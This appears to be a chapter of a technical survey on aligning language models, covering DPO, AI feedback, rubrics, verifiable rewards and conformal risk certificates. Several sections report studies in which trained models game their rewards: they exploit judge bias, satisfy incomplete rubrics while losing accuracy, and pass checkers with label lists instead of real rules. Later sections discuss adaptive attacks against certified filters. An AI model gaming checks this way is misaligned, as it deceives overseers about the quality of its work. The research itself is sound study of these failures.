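In the South African example, the reference model named Ramaphosa 40% of the time and Zuma 60%. At $\tau=1$, a policy that names them 75% and 25% of the time implies a score gap of $\log(0.75/0.40)-\log(0.25/0.60)$, or 1.5. The reward model gave the same gap, so the policy's probabilities can replace the reward model's scores.

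The $\sigma$ in the loss encodes the Bradley–Terry assumption, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes each answer has one hidden score. If majority preferences form a cycle, or a minority loses far more than the majority gains, DPO draws the wrong conclusions from the comparisons, just as a reward model does. Liu and colleagues think an explicit reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions may be wrong. Methods that work directly with preference probabilities, such as Xu and colleagues' method, don't assume hidden scores.

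Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven KL weights, and had GPT-4 judge how often the models' summaries beat the dataset's own. As the policies moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well. With a small KL weight, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. Overoptimisation was mildest with IPO and in the largest model.

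For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly had little relation to the win rate, so developers can't use them to decide when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no comparison includes C. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equally often. The policy can do that by giving each half the time, or by giving C 99.98% of the time and splitting the rest equally between A and B. A separate reward model would have no data on C either, but policy training would apply a KL penalty for moving so far towards C, which DPO never measures on the policy's own answers.

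Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, look at what happens when the reference model starts out badly wrong. The best KL-penalised policy favours the preferred answer only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)}{\tau}.$$

Suppose the reference model names Ramaphosa 10% of the time and Zuma 90%. With a score gap of 1.5 and $\tau=1$, the left side is −2.2 and the right side is −1.5, so the condition fails. The best policy names Ramaphosa only 33% of the time. For that policy, the DPO loss on this comparison has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, and the weight on further correction has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18. A developer watching the loss would see good progress, even though the policy still gives the wrong name two times out of three.

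Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only when this condition holds for every pair. That seems too strong, because $Z(x)$ cancels whether or not the condition holds. Both methods have the same optimum, including the one that favours Zuma, if the policy is flexible enough and there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between the methods matters more with real data. If the dataset has only one recorded choice for a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's implied gap widens, so the result depends on when training stops.

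Their remedy adds a margin to the loss. They prove that a large enough margin makes the best policy favour the preferred answer in every training pair. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the remedy raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%. But the guarantee covers only the training pairs, not new prompts, and the required margin depends on the true rewards, which are unknown. The margin also pushes the policy to favour the wrong answer when a pair is mislabelled. When the comparisons change, developers have to train the policy again, though they no longer have a reward model to refit.

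### AI feedback and written principles

In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of human raters. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Liu and colleagues describe its two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts, criticises its answers against a list of written principles and revises them, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. In the second, the model writes two answers to each prompt and an AI judge picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model or the policy itself.

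Using an AI judge saves money mainly on labels, which cost far less than labels from people. If the principles change, the judge can relabel old comparisons without anyone hiring raters, but the policy still needs new training.

The judge's labels estimate how often the judge would choose an answer, not how often people would. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 45% of the time, but the judge picks it 60% of the time. A thousand of the judge's labels would estimate the 60% to within about 3 percentage points, and a million to within 0.1, but collecting more labels would not move the estimate toward 45%. Any guarantee based on such labels alone therefore applies only to the judge's preferences.

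*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in one line. The paper writes the judge's score as

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's combined bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing $B$ instead of true quality. Researchers already know some of the ingredients of $B$. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, list the order of the answers, their length, their fluency, and whether the judge wrote them itself.

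Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summaries and dialogue. They also cite a method that combines many AI labels with a few good human ones and can provably recover people's preferences under its assumptions. The proof relies on the human labels to correct the AI judge.

### Checklists and rubrics

A judge may do better with specific questions than with a vague request to pick the better answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested this on 130,000 instructions from real chatbot users. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways an answer could fail, based on several answers of varying quality. These became weighted yes/no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?"

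The same model then graded two answers on every question, from 0 to 100. It gave 25 grades each time, and the researchers took the average. Where a program could check the point exactly, such as whether a word appeared, they averaged in its verdict too. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on some question and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs chosen by two reward models and by the judge without a checklist:

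| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose, by prompt) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

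The checklist improved every score in the table and scored highest on the three tests of following instructions. The Skywork reward model did better on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 3 hours for the DPO training. Cutting the grades per question from 25 to 3 reduced this to 32 hours and kept most of the gains, though results on FollowBench became less consistent. The method needs no human labels, but the judge's grading takes much of the compute, and anyone who rewrites the checklists has to run the grading again.

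Checklists also leave things out. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every list that the answer address the request directly. Checklist scores identified the safer of two answers 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork. The researchers warn that the method is no substitute for safety training.

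Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways that training against a rubric can go wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may be incomplete. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' work.

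The researchers looked at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy during training, according to its judge. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for.

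Using a better judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. It's much easier to list facts that an answer should mention than every way it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, while under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

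The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of AI models and the researchers ran each configuration only once. However, the panel's agreement with medical and scientific experts was within the range of the experts' agreement with each other.

They found a possible stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as long as training was teaching the policy what the rubric asked for. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The signal can help developers stop training in time, but it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

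Another partial remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy can't always rely on the same criteria. Hiding 30% to 50% worked best. It raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

### What a passed test settles

With verifiable rewards, a program replaces both the rater and the reward model. A test suite determines whether code gives the expected output on the tested inputs, and a proof checker determines whether each step of a proof follows from the stated axioms by the permitted rules. If developers also run the checking program when someone uses the model, they can reject every answer that fails, so users know that any answer they receive has passed. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on an average, and it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model or consistent raters.

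Training a model to pass a formal check assumes that passing is what people want. Suppose someone wants a proved-correct program for sorting lists and writes the formal requirement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof checker will correctly accept the proof. The person should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

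In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap for software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, most of which had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After allowing for this strictness, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

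The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism, so current systems may do better. METR looked at finished code, not at training, so the study doesn't show that training on tests caused the gap.

Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions.

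*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. The researchers gave models puzzles whose solution is a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the submitted rule gave the right label for each train. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed the right label for each train instead of giving a general rule, and these answers passed. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without such training didn't do this. The comparison suggests that the training encourages this shortcut, but the models also differ in many other ways.

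*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two opposing accounts of how a checker's errors affect training. In one, training tolerates the errors and any cheating comes from the base model, while in the other, training amplifies the cheating. The kind of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a checker accepts every correct answer and a random 20% of wrong ones, correct answers get an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours correct answers. But if the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind gets the same reward as a correct answer, and the policy may learn whichever is easier.

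Whether training against a faulty checker improves correctness also depends on the starting policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained small policies that could give correct answers, wrong answers that the checker accepts, and answers that it rejects. With one starting mixture, acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout the recorded training. With another, both rose, even though some accepted answers were wrong from the start. As an invented example, a policy's correct answers might fall from 30% to 20% while its wrongly accepted answers rise from 30% to 75%. Its pass rate would then rise from 60% to 95% even though it had become less useful.

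Developers can repair a checker by adding the missing tests, but the policy then needs more training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier repairs to checkers for format or wording instructions added a preference reward model or an AI judge. These additions use more memory and computation, and they bring back the learned score that the checker had replaced.

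Many tasks have no usable checker. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF because these rewards don't measure tone, helpfulness or safety. Sometimes a check exists but is too risky to run. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent, which nobody wants to test by issuing real refunds. On difficult tasks, correct answers may be too rare to learn from. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and writes 16 answers per step, 98% of the steps contain no correct answer.

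### Choosing answers at run time

Developers can also leave the policy as it is and use a reward model while it answers. Best-of-N sampling does this with whole answers. Reward-guided decoding does it word by word. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ most likely next tokens and pick the one with the highest

$$\text{language model's score}+w\times\text{reward model's score},$$

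where $w$ sets how much the reward model counts. Suppose token A has a language-model score of −0.5 and a reward of 0.2, and token B has −1.0 and 0.7. With $w=1.5$, A totals −0.2 and B totals 0.05, so the method picks B. If B deserved a reward of only 0.3, its total should have been −0.55, and the reward model's error has changed the answer.

This avoids policy training. If developers correct the reward model, they can use the new version immediately, whereas RLHF would need another round of PPO. They still have to refit the reward model, and the search adds computation to every question. With $k=10$, an answer of 128 tokens needs 1,280 reward scores. Best-of-16 needs only 16 scores, but the model has to generate 16 answers. A busy service could soon use more compute on the search than it saved on training.

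With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Khanov and colleagues raised the average reward by 19.6% compared with always picking the most likely token. The same reward model guided the search and measured this gain, so the figure mostly shows that the search works. GPT-4 rated the guided answers at least as good in 64% of comparisons, which is somewhat more independent evidence. When $w$ was too large, the answers became less relevant to the prompt, and eventually even the reward fell. The researchers suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately but lead to worse answers.

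Both methods search for high scores, so they inherit the reward model's errors and can overoptimise, as best-of-N sampling did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Because the policy stays fixed, developers can more easily use human ratings of the answers the search selects to set a cut-off with a proved error rate.

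## Can a guarantee be added after training?

A developer can use human ratings to set a proved limit on the harm in a finished model's answers without changing the model. The developer picks an automatic score, which in this section is higher for more harmful answers, then uses the ratings to choose a cut-off and blocks every answer that scores above it. The general method, conformal risk control, dates from the early 2020s.

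It works when loosening the cut-off can only add harm. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, set out the basic rule. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the harm on rated prompt $i$ with cut-off $\lambda$, and let $B$ be the greatest possible harm. With $n$ rated prompts, the developer picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)\Big)\le\alpha.$$

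The expected harm on the next prompt is then at most $\alpha$. Nobody has rated that prompt yet, so the formula counts its harm as the maximum, $B$. With 99 rated prompts, harm between 0 and 1, and a target of 0.05, the recorded harms can total at most 4. The proof requires the new prompt and the rated ones to be exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Prompts drawn independently from one population meet this condition.

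### A cut-off for the worst cases

The basic rule limits average harm, which can hide rare disasters. Chen and colleagues instead limit CVaR, the average harm over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For each rated prompt, the language model writes several candidate answers, and people rate all of them for harm. For each possible cut-off, the developer keeps the candidates with machine scores below it and records the worst human rating among them. If no candidate passes, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero harm. Raising the cut-off can only add candidates, so it never lowers the recorded rating.

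Take an invented prompt with four candidates. Their machine scores are 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, and people rate them 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.9. A cut-off of 0.4 lets the first two through, so the recorded rating is 0.1. A cut-off of 0.6 also lets the third through and raises the recorded rating to 0.3. This is prompt 10 in the table, which shows the recorded ratings for ten prompts:

| Prompt | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.8 |
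|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 6 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Average of the worst two** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| **Margin for chance** | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| **Upper bound** | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.47 |

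Suppose the developer wants the worst fifth of cases to average at most 0.3. The worst fifth of ten prompts is two prompts, and their average is the estimated CVaR. In general, if $r$ is the recorded rating and $1-\beta$ is the share of worst cases,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $t$ is the rating at which the worst share begins. For the cut-off of 0.6, $t=0.2$ gives $0.2+5\times0.01=0.25$, as in the table.

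The margin allows for the chance that these ten prompts were unusually harmless. To calculate it at 95% confidence, the developer raises every rating below $t$ to $t$, takes the standard deviation, divides it by $1-\beta$ and multiplies the result by $1.645/\sqrt n$. For the cut-off of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.032. Dividing it by $1-\beta$ gives 0.158, so the margin is $1.645\times0.158/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.08.

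The developer then chooses the largest cut-off for which the upper bound is within the target at that cut-off and at every lower one. Here that is 0.4, though the estimate alone would have allowed 0.6. The bound of 1.47 is higher than any possible rating, which suggests that the margin formula isn't reliable with so few prompts.

Because the developer records the worst passing candidate, the model can give the user any passing candidate, such as the most informative one. The method uses the machine score only to sort the answers, so reward scores don't need a fixed scale. If the score sorts them poorly, the method blocks more good answers, but the bound still holds.

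### A test without people

Chen and colleagues tried this on toxicity, using 10,000 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection. LLaMA 2 7B generated 40 answers to each prompt. They dropped awkward or repetitive answers and kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to test it. The targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 for the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases.

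No people rated the answers. The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier. For the machine scores, the researchers retrained Detoxify on skewed samples of online comments, which produced three scorers with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order.)

The measured risk stayed under the target with all three scorers, which is good evidence that the statistics work when the test prompts come from the same source as the rated ones. When a scorer correlated better with the "human" ratings, the model had to generate fewer answers before one passed.

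It is much weaker evidence about human judgement. Detoxify always gives the same text the same score, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people rated nearly identical exchanges very differently. Detoxify also scored the answers without the prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research.

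Using real people would also be expensive. Rating up to 32 answers to each of 6,000 prompts takes up to 192,000 ratings, which would cost up to $192,000 at $1 each or $1.9 million at $10 each. A developer could generate one answer per prompt and pay for only 6,000 ratings, but the model would then have to decline whenever that answer failed.

### Does the proof hold for a finite sample?

Chen and colleagues promise "finite-sample guarantees" in their introduction, but the theorem for their main method guarantees 95% confidence only as the number of rated prompts approaches infinity. The theorem also assumes that the recorded ratings vary continuously, but refusals all count as exactly zero and people usually rate in steps.

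The limit matters most for rare harm. Suppose the recorded rating is 0 for all 6,000 prompts in a sample. The standard deviation is then zero, so the margin is also zero and the method reports no risk. Yet if answers rated 1 occurred on 1 prompt in 5,000, a sample of this size would miss them 30% of the time. The true average would be only 0.002 for the worst tenth, but 0.2 for the worst thousandth.

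Chen and colleagues also give two more cautious versions that do hold for finite samples. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed share of ratings below any level can be from the true share. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is nowhere larger than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0175, so up to 1.75% of prompts could be worse than anything in the sample. The DKW bound assigns that 1.75% the maximum rating. Those prompts make up 17.5% of the worst tenth, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the bound can't fall below 0.175, even if every recorded rating is 0. Meeting the experiment's strictest target, 0.15, for the worst tenth is therefore impossible with 6,000 prompts and would take at least 8,200. For the worst hundredth, the bound stays at the maximum until there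 are more than 18,000 prompts.

The other version uses Berk–Jones statistics, which give tighter bounds at the extremes but take longer to compute. In the experiment, both versions kept risk further below the target than the main method and needed more samples per answer.

Yeh and colleagues found a finite-sample rule for CVaR that costs much less caution. They replace each harm $L$ in the basic rule with

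$$t+\frac{\max(L-t,0)}{1-\beta},$$

where the developer fixes $t$ without using the calibration ratings. With 6,000 prompts, allowing for the unrated one adds less than 0.002 to the bound for the worst tenth. On the ten-prompt example with $t=0.1$, the rule is stricter than Chen and colleagues' main method. Even the lowest cut-off gets a bound of 0.51, so the model would have to decline everything. With 30 prompts in the same proportions, the bound for a cut-off of 0.4 falls to 0.29, and the model could answer.

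The trade-off is that Yeh and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than Chen and colleagues'. It holds on average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a cut-off that is too loose. Chen and colleagues' guarantee limits how often that happens.

### What happens when no answer passes?

The calibrated rule counts a refusal as zero harm. To save computation when running the finished system, Chen and colleagues also suggest generating answers one at a time until one passes. If there is no limit on attempts, this procedure doesn't match the calibrated rule, because prompts that were refused in calibration now get answers.

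For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 rated prompts are hostile and none of their candidate answers passes, while the answers to the other 900 are harmless. The estimated CVaR for the worst tenth is 0. In use, the system keeps generating answers to hostile prompts until one falls below the cut-off. If people would rate those answers 0.5, the true CVaR is 0.5. To keep the guarantee, the developer should stop the system after the same number of candidates as in calibration, apply the same quality filters, and have it decline to answer if no candidate passes.

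Unlimited sampling can also be slow. If an answer to a prompt passes with probability $p$, the system needs $1/p$ tries on average. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half have 5%, the system needs an average of 10.6 tries per prompt, even though the average pass rate is 47.5%.

Counting refusals as zero also makes a cautious system look safer than its answers are. Suppose a model declines 950 of 1,000 prompts and people rate each of its 50 answers 0.5 for harm. The worst tenth contains those 50 answers and 50 refusals, so its average harm is 0.25, but a user who gets an answer faces a harm of 0.5.

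Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, counts only the answers that users receive. Let $\mu$ be the average error if the model answers everything, $M$ the largest possible error and $\alpha$ the target. If the model answers a share $p$ of prompts with an average error of at most $\alpha$, then

$$\mu\le\alpha p+M(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

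The right-hand side is the minimum share of prompts that the model must decline. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked out names in news text, its average error was 0.42, so it would have to decline at least 36% of prompts to reach a target of 0.10. For a 72-billion-parameter model, with an error of 0.24, the minimum was 16%. On a set of factual questions called NQ Open, the average error was 0.80 and the minimum was 78%.

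No improvement in the statistical method can get below this minimum, though a better model can. The result rules out useful certificates only for weak models on hard tasks. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20% error, and the best of three methods certified 80 of them. Across five random data splits, only one of its 409 certificates failed on the test data, well within the 10% failure rate the method allows. All the tasks had reference answers, so the certificates covered agreement with those answers, not human approval.

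### Certifying outputs and properties

Some users mainly need to know which outputs they can rely on. A hospital with 500 machine-written X-ray reports might want to use the good ones and send the rest to a radiologist. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a way to select reports so that the expected share of bad ones among those selected is at most $\alpha$.

The hospital needs past scans with expert reports. It uses some of them to train a small model that predicts whether a machine-written report is good enough, and keeps $n$ others for calibration. Each new report gets

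$$p_j=\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration reports predicted to be at least as good}}{n+1}.$$

A small $p_j$ means that few bad reports looked as good as this one. To select from $m$ new reports, the hospital uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many tests at once. The hospital finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest $p_j$ is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accepts the $k$ reports with the smallest values.

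With $\alpha=0.1$, for example, five reports might have values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the hospital accepts the first three. The 10% is an average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. If one of these three reports is bad, the share of bad reports is 33%. The method also ignores severity, so a report that misses a tumour counts the same as one that is poorly worded but harmless.

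The guarantee holds for finite samples of exchangeable cases, but its meaning depends on how the developer defines a good output. In Gui and colleagues' question-answering tests, an answer counted as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so a wrong answer could pass. When the calibration labels are themselves estimates, as in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026), the bound on the share of errors holds only asymptotically.

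In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) calibrate models that predict numbers to a required property, such as that predicted cancer survival should never rise with the stage of the disease. A model breaks this rule if it predicts 50 months at stage 2 and 54 at stage 3 for otherwise identical patients. Widening each prediction by 2 months either way gives ranges of 48 to 52 and 52 to 56. Both ranges include 52, and predicting 52 months for both stages follows the rule.

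Overman and colleagues use conformal risk control to choose how wide the ranges must be. They prove that the ranges then contain some function that approximately has the property, though the model's predictions may still violate it. This works because a program can test the property on a few inputs at a time. For a property such as tact, a developer would first need a test that people trust.

Conformal methods can also be used during training, but this doesn't necessarily give a guarantee. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to give more weight to preference labels on reliable answers. Across three datasets and three models, average scores from GPT-4o were 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 higher than with ordinary PPO or DPO. The developer still has to train the model, and its final outputs have no guarantee. Yeh and colleagues keep a guarantee while fine-tuning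 a model to perform well under calibration. This improved average performance on tumour images and battery storage, but it again requires refitting the model.

Developers also have to decide which worst cases to protect against, including when they calibrate a finished model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single policy that can switch between CVaR levels while in use, but gives no general rule for choosing the level for a particular application. It also leaves checking the safety gains with human raters to future work.

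### New prompts and deliberate attacks

A certificate applies to one whole system. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists what has to stay fixed: the model that writes the answers, the settings for generating them, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the population of user prompts. If any of these changes, the developer has to recompute the certificate on newly labelled examples.

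The average harm in the worst tenth of answers can depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts are hostile and lead to answers with a harm score of 0.5, while all other answers score 0. The worst tenth then averages 0.05. If hostile prompts rise to 10% of traffic, the worst tenth averages 0.5, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed.

In Kotte's experiments, cut-offs calibrated on one dataset missed the target on another in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cut-off during use didn't reduce the number of misses, because the new tasks were too hard for the target to be met. Developers can sometimes correct for a known shift by giving more weight to the rated prompts that resemble the new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this for CVaR but haven't worked it out, and the correction can't lower the refusal rate below Kotte's minimum.

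If the rated prompts include attacks, the certificate covers attacks of that kind at that frequency. It doesn't cover attackers who study the system and change their methods, for example by trying many variations of a prompt until one works. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a filter for attacks and warns that its bound has this limit.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) measured how much a change of attack can matter for AI agents that use software tools, with a 2% limit on violations. A cut-off calibrated on attacks whose exact wording appeared in the data allowed 4.8% violations on average, and 60% in the worst case, when that wording no longer appeared. After recalibration on the new attacks, the rate was at most 0.06%. Recalibration can therefore repair the guarantee, but only once the developer has examples of the new attack.

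A developer can also adjust the cut-off after every answer. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, the follow-up to the 2025 paper, use the update

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\gamma\,(\ell_t-\alpha),\qquad \ell_t=c_t+\frac{\max(R_t-c_t,0)}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $R_t$ is the harm in round $t$, $c_t$ is a running estimate of where the worst share begins, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the cut-off moves. For the worst tenth, with $c_t=0.1$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a harmless answer raises the cut-off by 0.005. An answer with a harm of 0.5 lowers it by 0.195, so it takes 39 harmless answers to undo one such answer.

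They prove that after $T$ rounds, the CVaR of the harms that occurred is at most $\alpha+C/\sqrt T$, even if an adversary chooses every prompt. But $C$ is large. When the CVaR covers the worst 15% of cases, their formulas put the excess $C/\sqrt T$ below 0.1 only after more than 20,000 rounds.

In tests with a small Llama model, the risk settled near its target of 0.1, even when the researchers made the answers more toxic over time. A fixed cut-off from the 2025 method kept the risk well below the target but blocked far more answers than necessary. Detoxify scores again replaced human ratings. Real raters would have to score each answer before the next update. Because the bound covers the whole sequence, an attacker can still get some harmful answers before the cut-off tightens.

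This guarantee, too, counts refusals as zero error. Kotte proves that if the developer learns the error only for answers the system gives, and conditions can change arbitrarily, no method that ever answers can guarantee a limit on the error among those answers. While the system declines, it gets no information about whether answering has become safe. Checking declined prompts as well provides that information. A monitor that had it exceeded the target in none of the 16 transfers, and still answered 65% to 97% of inputs where the target was achievable. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a related monitor whose bound holds at every moment of a single deployment instead of on average over many.

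### Groups and raters

A bound on average harm across all users can still allow high harm in one group. If teenagers send 5% of prompts and receive answers with an average harm of 0.4, while everyone else's answers are harmless, the average across all prompts is only 0.02. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* found a similar problem with the different input fields of software tools. With the 2% limit, one cut-off calibrated on all fields together succeeded in 12 of 24 combinations of model and tool set. A separate cut-off for each field succeeded in all 24, although the tools in each test were new.

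To set a separate cut-off for each group, a developer has to know which groups to check and collect ratings for each one. If the developer divides 6,000 rated prompts equally among 20 groups, each group gets 300, and the DKW margin rises from 0.0175 to 0.078. The bound for the worst tenth of each group then can't fall below 0.78.

All these methods assume that the ratings are correct. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that calibration on noisy labels gives a guarantee about the noisy labels, which doesn't automatically extend to the true ones. If raters notice only half of the harmful answers and rate the others 0, the true average harm could be 0.2 when the certified average is 0.1.

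Developers can correct for such mistakes if they know how common each kind is. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the right cut-off for systems that sort inputs into categories. The method assumes that mistakes depend only on the true category, not on the particular input. This is probably not true when people rate chatbot answers, since a subtle medical error is easier to miss than an insult.

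The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF can't replace these ratings directly, and Chen and colleagues leave an extension to such data for later work. They also allow the "human" score to be a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee would then apply to the reward model's score, and the gap between that score and people's judgements would return.

### How many ratings does a rare harm take?

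If harmful answers occur at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that the rate of harmful answers is below one in a million takes about 3 million ratings with no harmful answers, at a cost of $3 million to $30 million. If raters find one harmful answer, the number of ratings needed rises to about 4.7 million. If they miss half of the harmful answers, 3 million ratings with none found show only that the rate is below two in a million.

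Such low rates matter for large services. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service with a harm rate of one in a million and a million queries a day gives about one harmful answer a day.

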